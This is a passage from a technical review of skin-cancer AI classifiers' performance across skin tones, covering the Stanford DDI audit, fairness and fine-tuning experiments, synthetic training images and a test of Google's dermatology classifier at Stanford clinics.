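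Three other dermatologists rated the quality of the photographs. The team removed 13 poor ones and found no significant difference in quality between the light-skin and dark-skin groups. That left 656 images, which show 570 patients according to Stanford University, the host of the collection:

| Skin type | Images | Harmless | Cancers | Uncommon cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 208 | 159 | 49 | 7 |
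| III–IV | 241 | 167 | 74 | 9 |
| V–VI | 207 | 159 | 48 | 32 |

The numbers of cancers on light and dark skin are almost identical, but the kinds differ. The data in the last column affect nearly every result of the audit.

### The fall in AUC

ModelDerm was an existing program that its developers had put online. They had trained it mostly on clinical photographs of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm was a network that the Stanford team trained itself, following a classifier that Andre Esteva's team published in 2017, on a mixture of clinical and dermoscopic images of mainly white patients. For the third classifier, the team trained the same kind of network on HAM10000 alone. The AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

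| | Original test | DDI, types I–II | DDI, types V–VI | DDI, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) | 0.56 (0.51–0.61) |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) | 0.67 (0.62–0.71) |

Most of the fall in AUC was already present on light skin. DeepDerm's AUC dropped by 0.27 between its original test and the light-skin images in DDI, and by a further 0.11 between light and dark skin. The first drop was also the larger one for the other two classifiers, although the HAM10000 model's two drops were closer in size (0.20 and 0.15).

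The first drop likely has several causes. Every lesion in DDI looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy it, so the collection lacks the plainly harmless moles that are easy to classify as benign. The HAM10000 model was trained only on dermoscopic images, while DDI contains only ordinary photographs. This mismatch applies less to DeepDerm, whose training data included clinical photographs and images from Stanford, yet it performed worst of the three. Rulers and pen marks in the photographs may have contributed, since DeepDerm was wrong somewhat more often on images that contained them (a correlation of −0.20). They cannot explain its poor result on dark skin, because fewer of the dark-skin images had such marks.

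The second drop is less certain than it looks in the table. If the light-skin and dark-skin groups are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference in AUC is about −0.04 to 0.22 for ModelDerm, −0.03 to 0.25 for DeepDerm and 0.03 to 0.27 for the HAM10000 model. Only the last interval excludes zero. All three differences are in the same direction, which is some further evidence of a drop, but less than three separate studies would give, because all three depend on the same 97 cancers.

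### Missed cancers and misplaced thresholds

The differences in sensitivity are much larger. The counts below are the preprint's sensitivities multiplied by the number of cancers in each group. The intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, are slightly too narrow because they treat every image as a separate patient. The three dermatologists who rated the photographs also judged each lesion benign or malignant, and the last row uses their majority judgment.

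| | Cancers flagged, I–II | Cancers flagged, V–VI | Harmless flagged, I–II | Harmless flagged, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 20 of 49 (28–55%) | 6 of 48 (6–25%) | 25% | 11% |
| DeepDerm | 34 of 49 (55–80%) | 11 of 48 (13–37%) | 62% | 32% |
| HAM10000 model | 1 of 49 (0–11%) | 3 of 48 (2–17%) | 1% | 1% |
| Dermatologists | 41 of 49 (71–91%) | 19 of 48 (27–54%) | 40% | 21% |

DeepDerm found 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about six times in a million. ModelDerm found 41% and 12%, a difference that chance would produce one time in 400. If either program had been used to decide who should see a doctor, most of the dark-skinned patients with cancer would have been sent home.

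On light skin, DeepDerm flagged 69% of cancers and 62% of harmless lesions. On dark skin, it flagged harmless lesions (32%) more often than cancers (23%). Its balanced accuracy was about 54% on light skin and 45% on dark skin, compared with 50% for random guessing. The sensitivity gap of 46 percentage points therefore arose mainly because DeepDerm gave lower scores to dark-skin images of both cancers and harmless lesions. A lower threshold for dark skin would have caught more cancers, but because the AUC for dark skin was 0.50, it would also have flagged roughly the same share of harmless lesions.

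The HAM10000 model had a different problem. It had the highest AUC of the three and still cleared almost every lesion, cancers included. Daneshjou and colleagues had set the thresholds for DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model where each achieved its best F1 score on its original test images. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged lesions that really are cancers:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

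At that threshold, the HAM10000 model found 68% of the cancers in its own test set but about 6% of those in DDI. On DDI, it still scored cancers higher than harmless lesions more often than not, at least on light skin, but nearly all the cancers scored below the threshold. A developer could correct much of this by choosing a new threshold using a few hundred local images. The team deliberately kept the original thresholds because a company selling a finished product would normally set its threshold in advance too.

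The results for the unmatched group, types III and IV, do not fit a steady decline from light to dark skin. Subtracting the counts in the table from the overall totals implies that ModelDerm flagged about 48% of the cancers in this group, more than on types I and II. This does not show that ModelDerm works best on intermediate skin, because most of the group's cancers were common ones and its patients may differ in age and sex. However, conclusions drawn from DDI could be quite different depending on where one divides "light" from "dark".

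### How far the matching worked

Daneshjou and colleagues counted a disease as uncommon if fewer than one person in 10,000 gets it or, if no figures were published, if three specialists considered it uncommon. Their uncommon cancers include Kaposi sarcoma, cancers that have spread to the skin from elsewhere, and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that starts in the skin. These made up 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin but only 7 of the 49 on light skin. The rule that allowed a similar diagnosis when the same one was unavailable had kept the number of cancers nearly equal but let their types differ.

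A classifier trained mainly on melanoma and the common carcinomas would be expected to miss a skin lymphoma on anyone. To see how much this mattered, the team repeated the analysis without the uncommon diseases, harmless ones included:

| Common diseases only | AUC, I–II | AUC, V–VI | Cancers flagged, I–II | Cancers flagged, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.68 (0.58–0.77) | 0.70 (0.57–0.82) | 19 of 42 | 4 of 16 |
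| DeepDerm | 0.64 (0.54–0.75) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 30 of 42 | 5 of 16 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.75 (0.66–0.82) | 0.62 (0.47–0.77) | 1 of 42 | 1 of 16 |
| Dermatologists | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) | 0.81 (0.70–0.90) | 39 of 42 | 10 of 16 |

Across all skin types, the AUCs rose to 0.74 for ModelDerm, 0.64 for DeepDerm and 0.71 for the HAM10000 model, still well below the original results. ModelDerm's AUC gap between light and dark skin disappeared. Daneshjou and colleagues point out that ModelDerm's training images covered a wider range of skin tones than the other two classifiers' did, which could be the reason. But there were only 16 cancers on dark skin, so the comparison is very imprecise, and the true gap could still be as large as about 0.14 in favour of light skin. With so few cancers, the remaining AUC gaps of DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model could also be due to chance.

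ModelDerm's sensitivity to the common cancers was 45% on light skin and 25% on dark skin, and DeepDerm's was 71% and 31%. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier workshop version of the audit, found that the difference was statistically significant for DeepDerm (p = 0.007) but not for ModelDerm.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of how much of each sensitivity gap the disease mix explains. DeepDerm flagged 5 of the 16 common cancers on dark skin and therefore 6 of the 32 uncommon ones. If uncommon cancers had been as rare in the dark-skin group as in the light-skin group, its sensitivity on dark skin would have been:

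(42/49) × (5/16) + (7/49) × (6/32) = 29%

That is still 40 points below its sensitivity on light skin, so the disease mix accounts for only about 6 of the 46 points. For ModelDerm, the same calculation narrows the gap from 28 points to 18, and for the dermatologists from 44 to 26. These estimates depend heavily on the 16 common cancers, but they suggest that disease mix explains part of each gap and probably not all of it.

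DDI has too few cases to settle the question. In a 2026 reanalysis with 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, Kunwor and colleagues found small performance gaps that did not consistently favor any group.

Biopsy gives DDI dependable labels, but it also limits what the audit can show, because a cancer could enter the collection only if a doctor had already suspected something. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, those cancers are missing from DDI, and nobody knows how the classifiers would have scored them. All the patients also came from one centre in California. Stanford later released a second collection, DDI-2, with images of patients who identify as Asian.

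### Less accurate labels on dark skin

The three dermatologists' judgements matter because developers often use such judgements as training labels. The preprint's text gives the dermatologists' sensitivity as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark skin, but its supplementary table gives 84% and 40%. The table is very probably right, because the p-value in the text, about nine in a million, fits the table's figures and is far too small for those in the text.

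Based on the table's figures, a collection labelled by these three dermatologists would record 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as benign, compared with 8 of the 49 on light skin. In Jones and Glocker's experiments, mislabelling a random quarter of one group's diseased patients did not significantly harm skin classifiers. Here the error rate on dark skin is 60%, and the errors are not random, since the dermatologists missed 23 of the 32 uncommon cancers on dark skin and 6 of the 16 common ones.

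The dermatologists recognised uncommon cancers at nearly the same low rate on light skin (2 of 7) and dark skin (9 of 32). For common diseases, their AUC was the same on light and dark skin, but they caught 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin, and also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. So for common diseases they seem to have told cancers from harmless lesions about equally well in both groups, but to have needed stronger evidence before calling a lesion on dark skin malignant. When labels are set by majority vote, this higher threshold produces wrong labels.

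Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that poor colour balance in photographs, the difficulty of capturing redness on dark skin and the scarcity of dark skin in teaching materials may all have contributed to the three readers' results. They make no claim about how dermatologists perform in general, and three readers are too few to support one. In a clinic, a doctor can also feel the lesion and ask how long it has been there.

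Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but its certainty is rated very low. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Only three studies looked at misdiagnosis in real patients, and none took place where most people have dark skin, so the review cannot show whether participants lacked practice with darker skin or the diseases were harder to see on it. In some studies, certain conditions were easier to recognise on darker skin, including tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment.

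How such labels affect a classifier depends on what developers train it to predict. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an experiment by Achim Hekler's team in which a melanoma classifier trained on dermatologists' votes did significantly worse than one trained on pathologists' diagnoses. They also suggest that HAM10000's biopsy-confirmed cancers may be one reason the model trained on it had the best AUC on DDI, even though the dataset covers a narrow range of diseases and has no clinical photographs.

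### Fairness training and fine-tuning

The team tried two ways of closing the gap. In the first, they retrained DeepDerm on its existing images with three methods that other researchers had designed to make networks perform more evenly across groups. Instead of the average penalty over all images, GroupDRO minimises the penalty of whichever group is doing worst:

L = max over groups g of (average penalty in group g)

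CORAL and CDANN work on the list of numbers the network computes from an image before it gives a score. CORAL adds a penalty if the averages and correlations of these numbers differ between groups. CDANN trains a second network to guess an image's group from the numbers, and trains the classifier to produce numbers that make this guess fail.

GroupDRO, CDANN and CORAL did not improve DeepDerm's performance on dark skin. The AUC on Fitzpatrick types V and VI was 0.50 with GroupDRO, 0.48 with CDANN and 0.45 with CORAL, compared with 0.50 for the original DeepDerm. On types I and II, it stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Daneshjou and colleagues conclude that the limitation is the lack of diverse training data.

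The experiment shows only that the three methods could not make up for missing images and missing labels at once. All three require a group label for each image, but DeepDerm's training images had no skin type labels. The team used each image's source instead, assuming that skin colour varied between sources. Five sources and two classes, benign and malignant, gave ten groups, none of which consisted of dark-skinned patients. If every source was mostly light-skinned, the groups gave GroupDRO no basis for weighting dark skin more heavily. The experiment did not test the methods on a training set with plenty of labelled dark-skin images.

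The second approach was to fine-tune DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model on DDI itself. ModelDerm was left out because the team could use it only through its website and had no access to its weights. They trained on 60% of the images, used 20% to decide which version of the weights to keep and tested on the remaining 20%, then repeated this with 20 different random splits. The average AUCs were:

| | Before, I–II | Before, V–VI | After, I–II | After, V–VI |
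|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) | 0.74 (0.69–0.80) |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 (0.72–0.80) | 0.77 (0.74–0.80) |

The gap closed because results on dark skin improved, with no loss on light skin. Both networks also overtook the dermatologists on dark skin, where the dermatologists' AUC was 0.62. That comparison slightly favours the networks, because the dermatologists' score for each lesion was the number of "malignant" votes, from zero to three, which produces many ties.

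This is the audit's most encouraging result, but the evidence for it is limited. Each test portion held only about ten cancers on dark skin. The intervals describe an average over repeated splits of the same collection, so they understate the uncertainty about new patients. The preprint describes balancing the splits by skin type and diagnosis, but does not mention keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of each split. The test images also came from the same clinics as the training images, so the result does not show whether the improvement would carry over to another hospital.

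The result does not show that the gap narrowed because the new images included dark skin, either. Fine-tuning also added smartphone photographs, suspicious lesions and diseases that had been rare in the networks' earlier training data. On average, about 19 of the 32 uncommon cancers on dark skin would have been in the training portion. None of HAM10000's seven classes covers those diseases, so the HAM10000 model had the most to learn about the cancers in the dark-skin group. Fine-tuning on light-skin images alone and measuring the remaining gap would have been a useful control, but the preprint does not report one.

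Companies also face a legal obstacle, because Stanford University allows only non-commercial research with DDI and forbids its use in patient care. Developers can still learn from the example and collect their own local images. Researchers continue to use DDI to test newer models.

### Pooled results since the audit

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis by Tjiu and Lu (2025), is the most direct attempt to combine later results. It includes 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images. Tjiu and Lu calculate a pooled AUC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI from six of the studies. They describe the difference as a consistent performance gap and rate the certainty of their overall AUC estimate as moderate.

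The data behind the difference of 0.07 are unreliable, although the figure sounds plausible. Tjiu and Lu list the Stanford audit as a test of one network, a ResNet-50, on 1,850 images, with an AUC of 0.90. But the audit tested three classifiers on 656 images, and none reached an AUC above 0.67 on the full set. It also grouped patients by skin type as I–II, III–IV and V–VI, so the preprint has no figure for types I to III to pool. Elsewhere in their paper, Tjiu and Lu list another of the six studies, led by Philipp Tschandl in 2020, as reporting only accuracy, which would leave no AUC to combine. They also class two studies of spectroscopy devices, which measure how skin scatters light, as studies of clinical photographs.

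Tjiu and Lu's entry for *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, by Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, is also wrong. It places the study in Taiwan and gives a single AUC of 0.88. Chiou and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Stanford audit, recruited 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic between 2020 and 2023. They tested four existing models on the patients' lesions. ModelDerm's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.86 in an earlier validation by its developers. A version of DeepDerm found 28% of the cancers.

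The skin-tone result in MIDAS is the reverse of the pooled one. ModelDerm was right on 78% of lesions on types III to VI and 59% on types I and II. Accuracy depends on how many of the lesions are cancers, and the difference in F1 score was much smaller, 0.57 against 0.53. Chiou and colleagues suggest that ModelDerm may have benefited from training data collected largely in South Korea. Only 16.8% of the patients had types III to VI, and they list the low number with types IV to VI as a limitation, so MIDAS provides little evidence of how ModelDerm performs on the darkest skin.

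A German study in the pool has the same weakness. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024), Heinlein, Maron and colleagues tested an open-source melanoma classifier on 1,571 suspicious lesions from seven hospitals. Only 44 of the lesions were on skin types IV to VI, and ten of those were melanomas. The AUC on type IV was 0.985, higher than on any of the lighter types, but that figure is based on only nine melanomas. Types V and VI together had five lesions, including one melanoma.

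In a newer meta-analysis, *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) included only prospective studies, which recruit patients before anyone knows their diagnosis. Across 11 studies with more than 2,500 participants, they found that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well, but they also found a high risk of bias in how the studies selected patients and ran the AI. The meta-analysis does not replace Tjiu and Lu's estimate of the gap between light and dark skin, because it set out to compare AI with dermatologists.

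## Experiments that change the mix of training images

An audit can show that a classifier performs worse on dark skin, but not whether missing training images are the cause. To test that, researchers have to change the training images and keep everything else the same. Fine-tuning on DDI was not such a test, because it changed more than the range of skin tones. Other teams have given more weight to images they already had, replaced one group's images with another's, or added synthetic ones.

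### Giving rare skin colours more weight

In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) gave images of rare skin colours more weight in the training loss. They used HAM10000 and treated skin colour as a continuous quantity instead of sorting it into six types. For each image, they masked out hair and the lesion, calculated the ITA of every remaining pixel and drew a histogram of these angles. They then built a typical histogram from the median height of each bar across the training set.

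They then expressed the difference between each image's histogram and the typical one as a distance d between 0 and 1. From the training images they estimated f(d), which is high where many images have about the same distance and low where few do. The weight of an image was:

w(d) = 1 − (f(d) − lowest f) / (highest f − lowest f)

The method weights each image by how rare its distance from the typical histogram is. An image at the most common distance gets a weight of 0, and one at the rarest gets a weight of 1. This weight multiplies the image's cross-entropy loss. An unusually pale image can be as far from the typical histogram as a dark one, so the method raises the weight of both.

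Paxton and colleagues compared eleven ways to measure the distance between two histograms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the two cumulative curves. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the angles would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. Fidelity similarity measures overlap by summing √(p × q) over all bars, where p and q are the bar's heights in the two histograms. Kullback–Leibler divergence is large if an image has many pixels at angles that are rare in the typical histogram.

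To see whether rarity went with errors, they sorted the test images into bins by distance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the number of training images in a bin and the accuracy in that bin. A value of 1 means that accuracy always rises with the number of training images. These are the correlations before and after reweighting for four of the measures and all three networks:

| | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | Vision Transformer |
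|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.85 → 0.46 | 0.49 → 0.88 | 0.81 → 0.95 |
| Wasserstein | −0.43 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.09 → −0.06 |
| Fidelity | 0.38 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.15 | −0.36 → 0.08 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.95 → 0.40 | −0.20 → −0.74 | −0.74 → 0.40 |

Before reweighting, all three networks were more accurate on common skin colours when measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. When measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, ResNet50 was much more accurate on common colours, but the Vision Transformer was much less accurate on them. The Kullback–Leibler values are consistent with a comparison of only four or five bins, where one misclassified image can change the ranking. Paxton and colleagues note that single images distort the results in bins with few images.

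The paper describes the improvement from reweighting as consistent, but its full results do not support this. Across the eleven measures and three networks, the correlation moved closer to zero in 14 of 33 cases and further from it in 18. The paper recommends fidelity similarity, the only measure for which the correlation shrank in all three networks. If the 14 reductions had been distributed at random among the measures within each network, at least one measure would have shown a reduction in all three about half the time.

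The results by skin type are no clearer. The test set had 1,585 images of type I, 12 of type V and four of type VI, as estimated by ITA, which often classifies shadowed skin as dark. With fidelity weights, ResNet50 correctly classified three of the four type VI images, up from one, but ten of the 12 type V images, down from 11, for a net gain of one image across the two darkest types. Its accuracy on type I fell from 83.7% to 81.7%, or about 32 more errors.

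Some of the rare colours may be image artefacts. Within type I, the estimated accuracy of ResNet50 fell by about 20% as ITA rose from 60° to 120°, and Paxton and colleagues conclude that light-skinned people with unusual tones are also at risk. But an ITA above 90° requires a negative b*, which means the skin looks blue in the picture. Healthy skin is normally yellowish, so these pictures probably had a colour cast from the lighting or from later correction.

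Reweighting also cannot add a lesion missing from the collection. If the training images had the same mix of skin types as the test images, only about 65 counted as type V or VI.

### Changing one group's share of the images

Earlier work had found that adding images of a group sometimes improves results for that group and sometimes has no effect. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of training images to investigate why. They propose that the effect depends on the list of numbers from which a network computes its score. If cancers in men and women produce similar lists, and so do harmless lesions, then what the network learns from one sex works for the other, and the mix hardly matters. If the lists differ between groups, the network needs examples from each group.

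They measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is 0 if two groups' lists have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. They calculated it separately for diseased and healthy cases, so that a difference in disease frequency would not affect it. For a network whose earlier layers stay fixed, they proved that changing the mix can alter a group's balanced accuracy only within a limit:

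change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2 × distance + change in overall accuracy

If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy does not change, a group's accuracy can change by at most four percentage points. The proof sets only an upper limit, so a large distance allows a large change but does not guarantee one.

For the experiments, they fine-tuned each network on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The skin network learned to separate malignant from benign lesions in HAM10000. Others learned to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and toxic remarks among online comments. The table gives the fitted change in a group's balanced accuracy as its share rises from nothing to everything, with all the weights open to change:

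| Data | Groups | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| Skin | Central body or extremities | 8.2 |
| Skin | Sex | 5.8 |
| Skin | Under or over 50 | 4.9 |
| Skin | Random split | −1.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 |
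| Comments | Gender mentioned or not | 2.3 |

The mix mattered more for skin images than for X-rays, even for the same characteristic, such as sex. Part of the reason may be that the skin network had less data. Its first round of training used 2,000 images, compared with 33,237 for the X-ray network, and in a separate test on X-rays, the mix mattered slightly more when the fine-tuning set was smaller. Alloula and colleagues checked simpler explanations, but for skin images, neither a group's rarity in the first round of training, nor the network's initial accuracy on it, nor its share of cancers predicted how much it would gain from more images.

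Separation did better across the three kinds of data, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when all the weights could change. The evidence is weakest for skin, where it comes from five ways of splitting 1,000 test images. Even the random split had a distance above 0.25, so the proven limit allows changes of more than 50 points, which is too loose to be useful. Body site also fits the hypothesis badly, because the distance between central and extremity lesions was about the same as for a random split, but the training mix still changed accuracy by eight points.

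A further experiment on X-rays suggests that separation is a cause of the mix's effect and not just a sign of it. When Alloula and colleagues penalized separation during the first round of training, the average effect of the mix fell from one percentage point to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%.

The experiments on skin images did not compare skin tones, because HAM10000 has no skin tone labels. The groups that differed most in these experiments were usually those whose images looked different, such as X-ray views, and skin tone also changes how an image looks. Jones and Glocker found that a network can usually tell light skin from dark. Balancing skin tones in the training data would therefore probably matter, although a network that can recognise a group does not necessarily need different features to diagnose it.

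### Adding synthetic patients

When real images are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones, usually with a diffusion model. This is a network that learns to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, guided by a label such as "melanoma". The best-known early test is reported in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a diffusion model on skin photographs from a US teledermatology service and unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia. They then generated equal numbers of images for each group, kept the original disease frequencies and trained a classifier on the real and synthetic images together.

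The largest gains in dermatology concerned sex, not skin tone. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues cut the training set to at most 100 images of men. With synthetic images, sensitivity for high-risk conditions was 27.3% higher than the baseline's on US images and 63.5% higher on Australian ones, where the gap between the sexes shrank to less than a seventh of its size. The Australian result is a somewhat weaker test of performance on unfamiliar data, because the generator had trained on unlabelled images from the same source. For skin tone, the team's 2023 preprint reports that synthetic images narrowed the gap or left it unchanged, but they could check this only on US images because the other two sets had no skin-tone labels.

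Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, worked with dark skin directly. They turned DDI's 656 photographs into more than 266,000 synthetic ones. They erased lesions to obtain healthy skin, pasted real lesions onto other patients' skin and, for diseases with at least ten examples, generated new lesions on light, medium and dark skin. Accuracy on real DDI images was:

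| Training images | All | I–II | III–IV | V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 82.4% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Synthetic only | 86.4% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Training on synthetic images raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on dark skin by the equivalent of about eight of DDI's 207 dark-skin images. Fine-tuning on real images afterwards raised average accuracy to 90.9%. A program that called every lesion benign would score 74%, and the paper does not report sensitivity, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from detecting more cancers. Carrión and Norouzi excluded synthetic images based on a test image, but they do not describe retraining the generator for each test, so the generator may still have learned from test images.

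The researchers also tested whether the benefit carried over to another collection. For a classifier trained on DDI and tested on a checked part of Fitzpatrick17k, synthetic images raised accuracy from 60.5% to 74.4%. The paper says this test set has 55 images, but its percentages are consistent with 43, of which 11 show dark skin. If the set has 43 images, the classifier got six more right, none of them showing dark skin. For a classifier trained on Fitzpatrick17k and tested on DDI, synthetic images lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 74.3%.

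### Whether the pictures show the right disease

A synthetic image of melanoma on dark skin is useful only if it looks like melanoma on dark skin. In the most direct check, from Ktena and colleagues' preprint, three dermatologists each rated 488 synthetic images of eight conditions. They found half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition in 56% of cases, close to the 54% for real images. The preprint gives no separate figures for dark skin, and the generator was trained on fewer than 50 examples of melanoma. Carrión and Norouzi list as a limitation that no dermatologist reviewed their images.

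Recolouring existing pictures is riskier. Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, made 5,000 "dark" images by mixing 20% of a generated picture with 80% of a uniform brown. This shrinks every contrast to a fifth, so a brightness difference of 50 between a mole and the skin around it becomes 10. Kabir describes the generator's inputs as random noise and a skin tone, with no diagnosis. Kabir assigned diagnoses afterwards to match the proportions in HAM10000, so an image labelled "melanoma" may not look like melanoma. Adding the synthetic images raised a classifier's accuracy over seven classes from 17.7% to 24.9%, but Kabir reports no results by skin tone. Two thirds of HAM10000's images are moles, so answering "mole" every time would be far more accurate on that collection.

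Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, added 808 synthetic dark-skin images to an ISIC collection, and their classifier reached 92.14% accuracy. That figure may be a poor measure of cancer detection, because the classifier separated growths of pigment cells from all other growths, which puts melanomas and harmless moles in the same class. The test set also mixed real and synthetic images. Their evidence is better for outlining lesions, which improved on held-out real images.

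General image generators can produce dark skin fairly often and still fail to depict the right disease. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* reports a test of four such programs, which Lucie Joerg and her team ran in mid-2024. Adobe Firefly produced the most dark skin, in 38.1% of its images, but raters judged fewer than 1% of its images to show the intended condition, compared with 15% across all four programs. Newer generators may well do better.

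Checking whether synthetic images pass for photographs is an even weaker test. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, two dermatologists told real from synthetic melanomas with an average accuracy of 66.5%. This measures how realistic the images look, not whether they show the signs of disease correctly. *When expertise fails*, a study of synthetic vitiligo images, notes that the field has no standard clinical benchmark for distinguishing realism from clinical correctness.

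### When more images of a group help

More images of a group should help most when its cancers have signs that a network cannot learn from other patients, such as the ridge pattern of acral melanoma. Developers also have to retrain enough of the network to learn those signs. When Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the skin network, the effect of image source fell from 12.9 points to 2.0, and the effect of sex from 5.8 to 0.4. Groh and colleagues also retrained only the last layers in their experiment on skin types, so they may have underestimated how much the training images matter.

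Adding images from an underrepresented group does little when the same signs indicate disease in both groups, as seems to be the case for men and women on chest X-rays. Giving extra weight to a few dozen existing images is also a poor substitute for adding images of new patients, and adding cases of a rare disease may help some people more than adding images of more skin tones. Synthetic images can do harm if they misrepresent the disease. Ktena and colleagues recommend using them only while also collecting more real data.

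These experiments cannot predict how many cancers a clinic would catch. Alloula and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed, so each image added for one group replaced one from the other. A developer who collects more images can keep the old ones. Improvements may also be lost when a model is used at a different hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which mainly covers radiology, found that methods could narrow performance gaps between groups on data like the training data, but that this fairness did not carry over to data from elsewhere.

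Checking for this requires images of real patients from every group, which test sets often lack too. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) found no real melanoma images for many combinations of age, sex and skin type in the MILK10k collection, and used synthetic images for testing instead. But if a generator draws melanoma on dark skin incorrectly, a classifier could pass such a test and still miss the real disease.

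## Google's classifier at Stanford: skin tone or disease mix

Clinics differ in both the diseases they see and their patients' skin tones, so a classifier may do badly at a new clinic because its training data lacks images of the diseases seen there, rather than of skin like its patients'. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this explanation in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. They tested a Google skin classifier on patients from Stanford's clinics and found that its errors were associated with the type of disease but not with skin type. In September 2026 Kunwor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using public models and images. Both studies give good evidence that diseases missing from the training data matter a great deal, but neither has enough dark-skinned patients to show that skin tone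 matters little.

### The test at Stanford

Google's classifier covers skin disease in general, not only cancer. It takes up to six photographs and the answers to 25 questions about the patient's background, symptoms and medical history, and it scores each of 419 conditions. Google trained it on 41,290 cases with 194,461 images, most of them taken by clinicians. Only 204 conditions appeared as the main diagnosis in these cases, so about half of the 419 were never the main diagnosis in the training data.

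The test cases came from a system through which doctors at 22 clinics, most of them in primary care, asked Stanford dermatologists for advice between November 2015 and January 2021. Rikhye and colleagues started with 2,500 cases and analysed about 2,250. Clinic staff had taken the photographs in about three quarters of them, and patients had taken their own in the rest. Three dermatologists independently diagnosed each case from the photographs and history, and their combined ranking supplied the reference diagnosis. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which that diagnosis was among the classifier's three highest-scoring conditions. The Stanford dermatologists who had originally answered the requests were scored the same way:

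| Top-3 accuracy | Classifier | Stanford dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic photographs | 73.6% (71.2–75.9) | 78.7% (76.4–80.9) |
| Patients' photographs | 70.7% (66.3–74.8) | 87.3% (83.7–90.3) |

The classifier's accuracy was 82.6% on new cases from the sources that had supplied its training data. At Stanford, its accuracy was 9 points lower on clinic photographs and 12 points lower on patients' own. It often listed the right disease but ranked it too low. When it could list up to seven conditions in uncertain cases, its accuracy rose to 84.6% on clinic photographs and 82.5% on patients' photographs.

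### Disease mix as an explanation

Rikhye and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each of several characteristics related to the chance of a correct answer, holding the others constant. Age, sex and skin type had no significant association with accuracy for either the classifier or the dermatologists. Disease category was associated with the classifier's accuracy, which was higher for growths, inflammatory diseases and hair disorders. The classifier was also more accurate when the three reference dermatologists agreed, and less accurate when clothes or background filled much of the picture.

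Acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles were more common in the training data than at Stanford, while infections such as ringworm and shingles were more common at Stanford. To test the effect of this difference, the team drew 500 cases for each type of photograph, matching the disease mix in the training data. The classifier's accuracy rose by 10.0 points on clinic photographs and 8.4 points on patients' photographs. The dermatologists' accuracy changed by less than two points on either type, so the matched cases were not just easier for everyone.

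The team also did the reverse, drawing cases from the classifier's familiar sources in Stanford's proportions. This produced a much smaller change:

| Disease mix | Familiar sources | Stanford, clinic photographs | Stanford, patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 82.6% | 83.6% | 79.1% |
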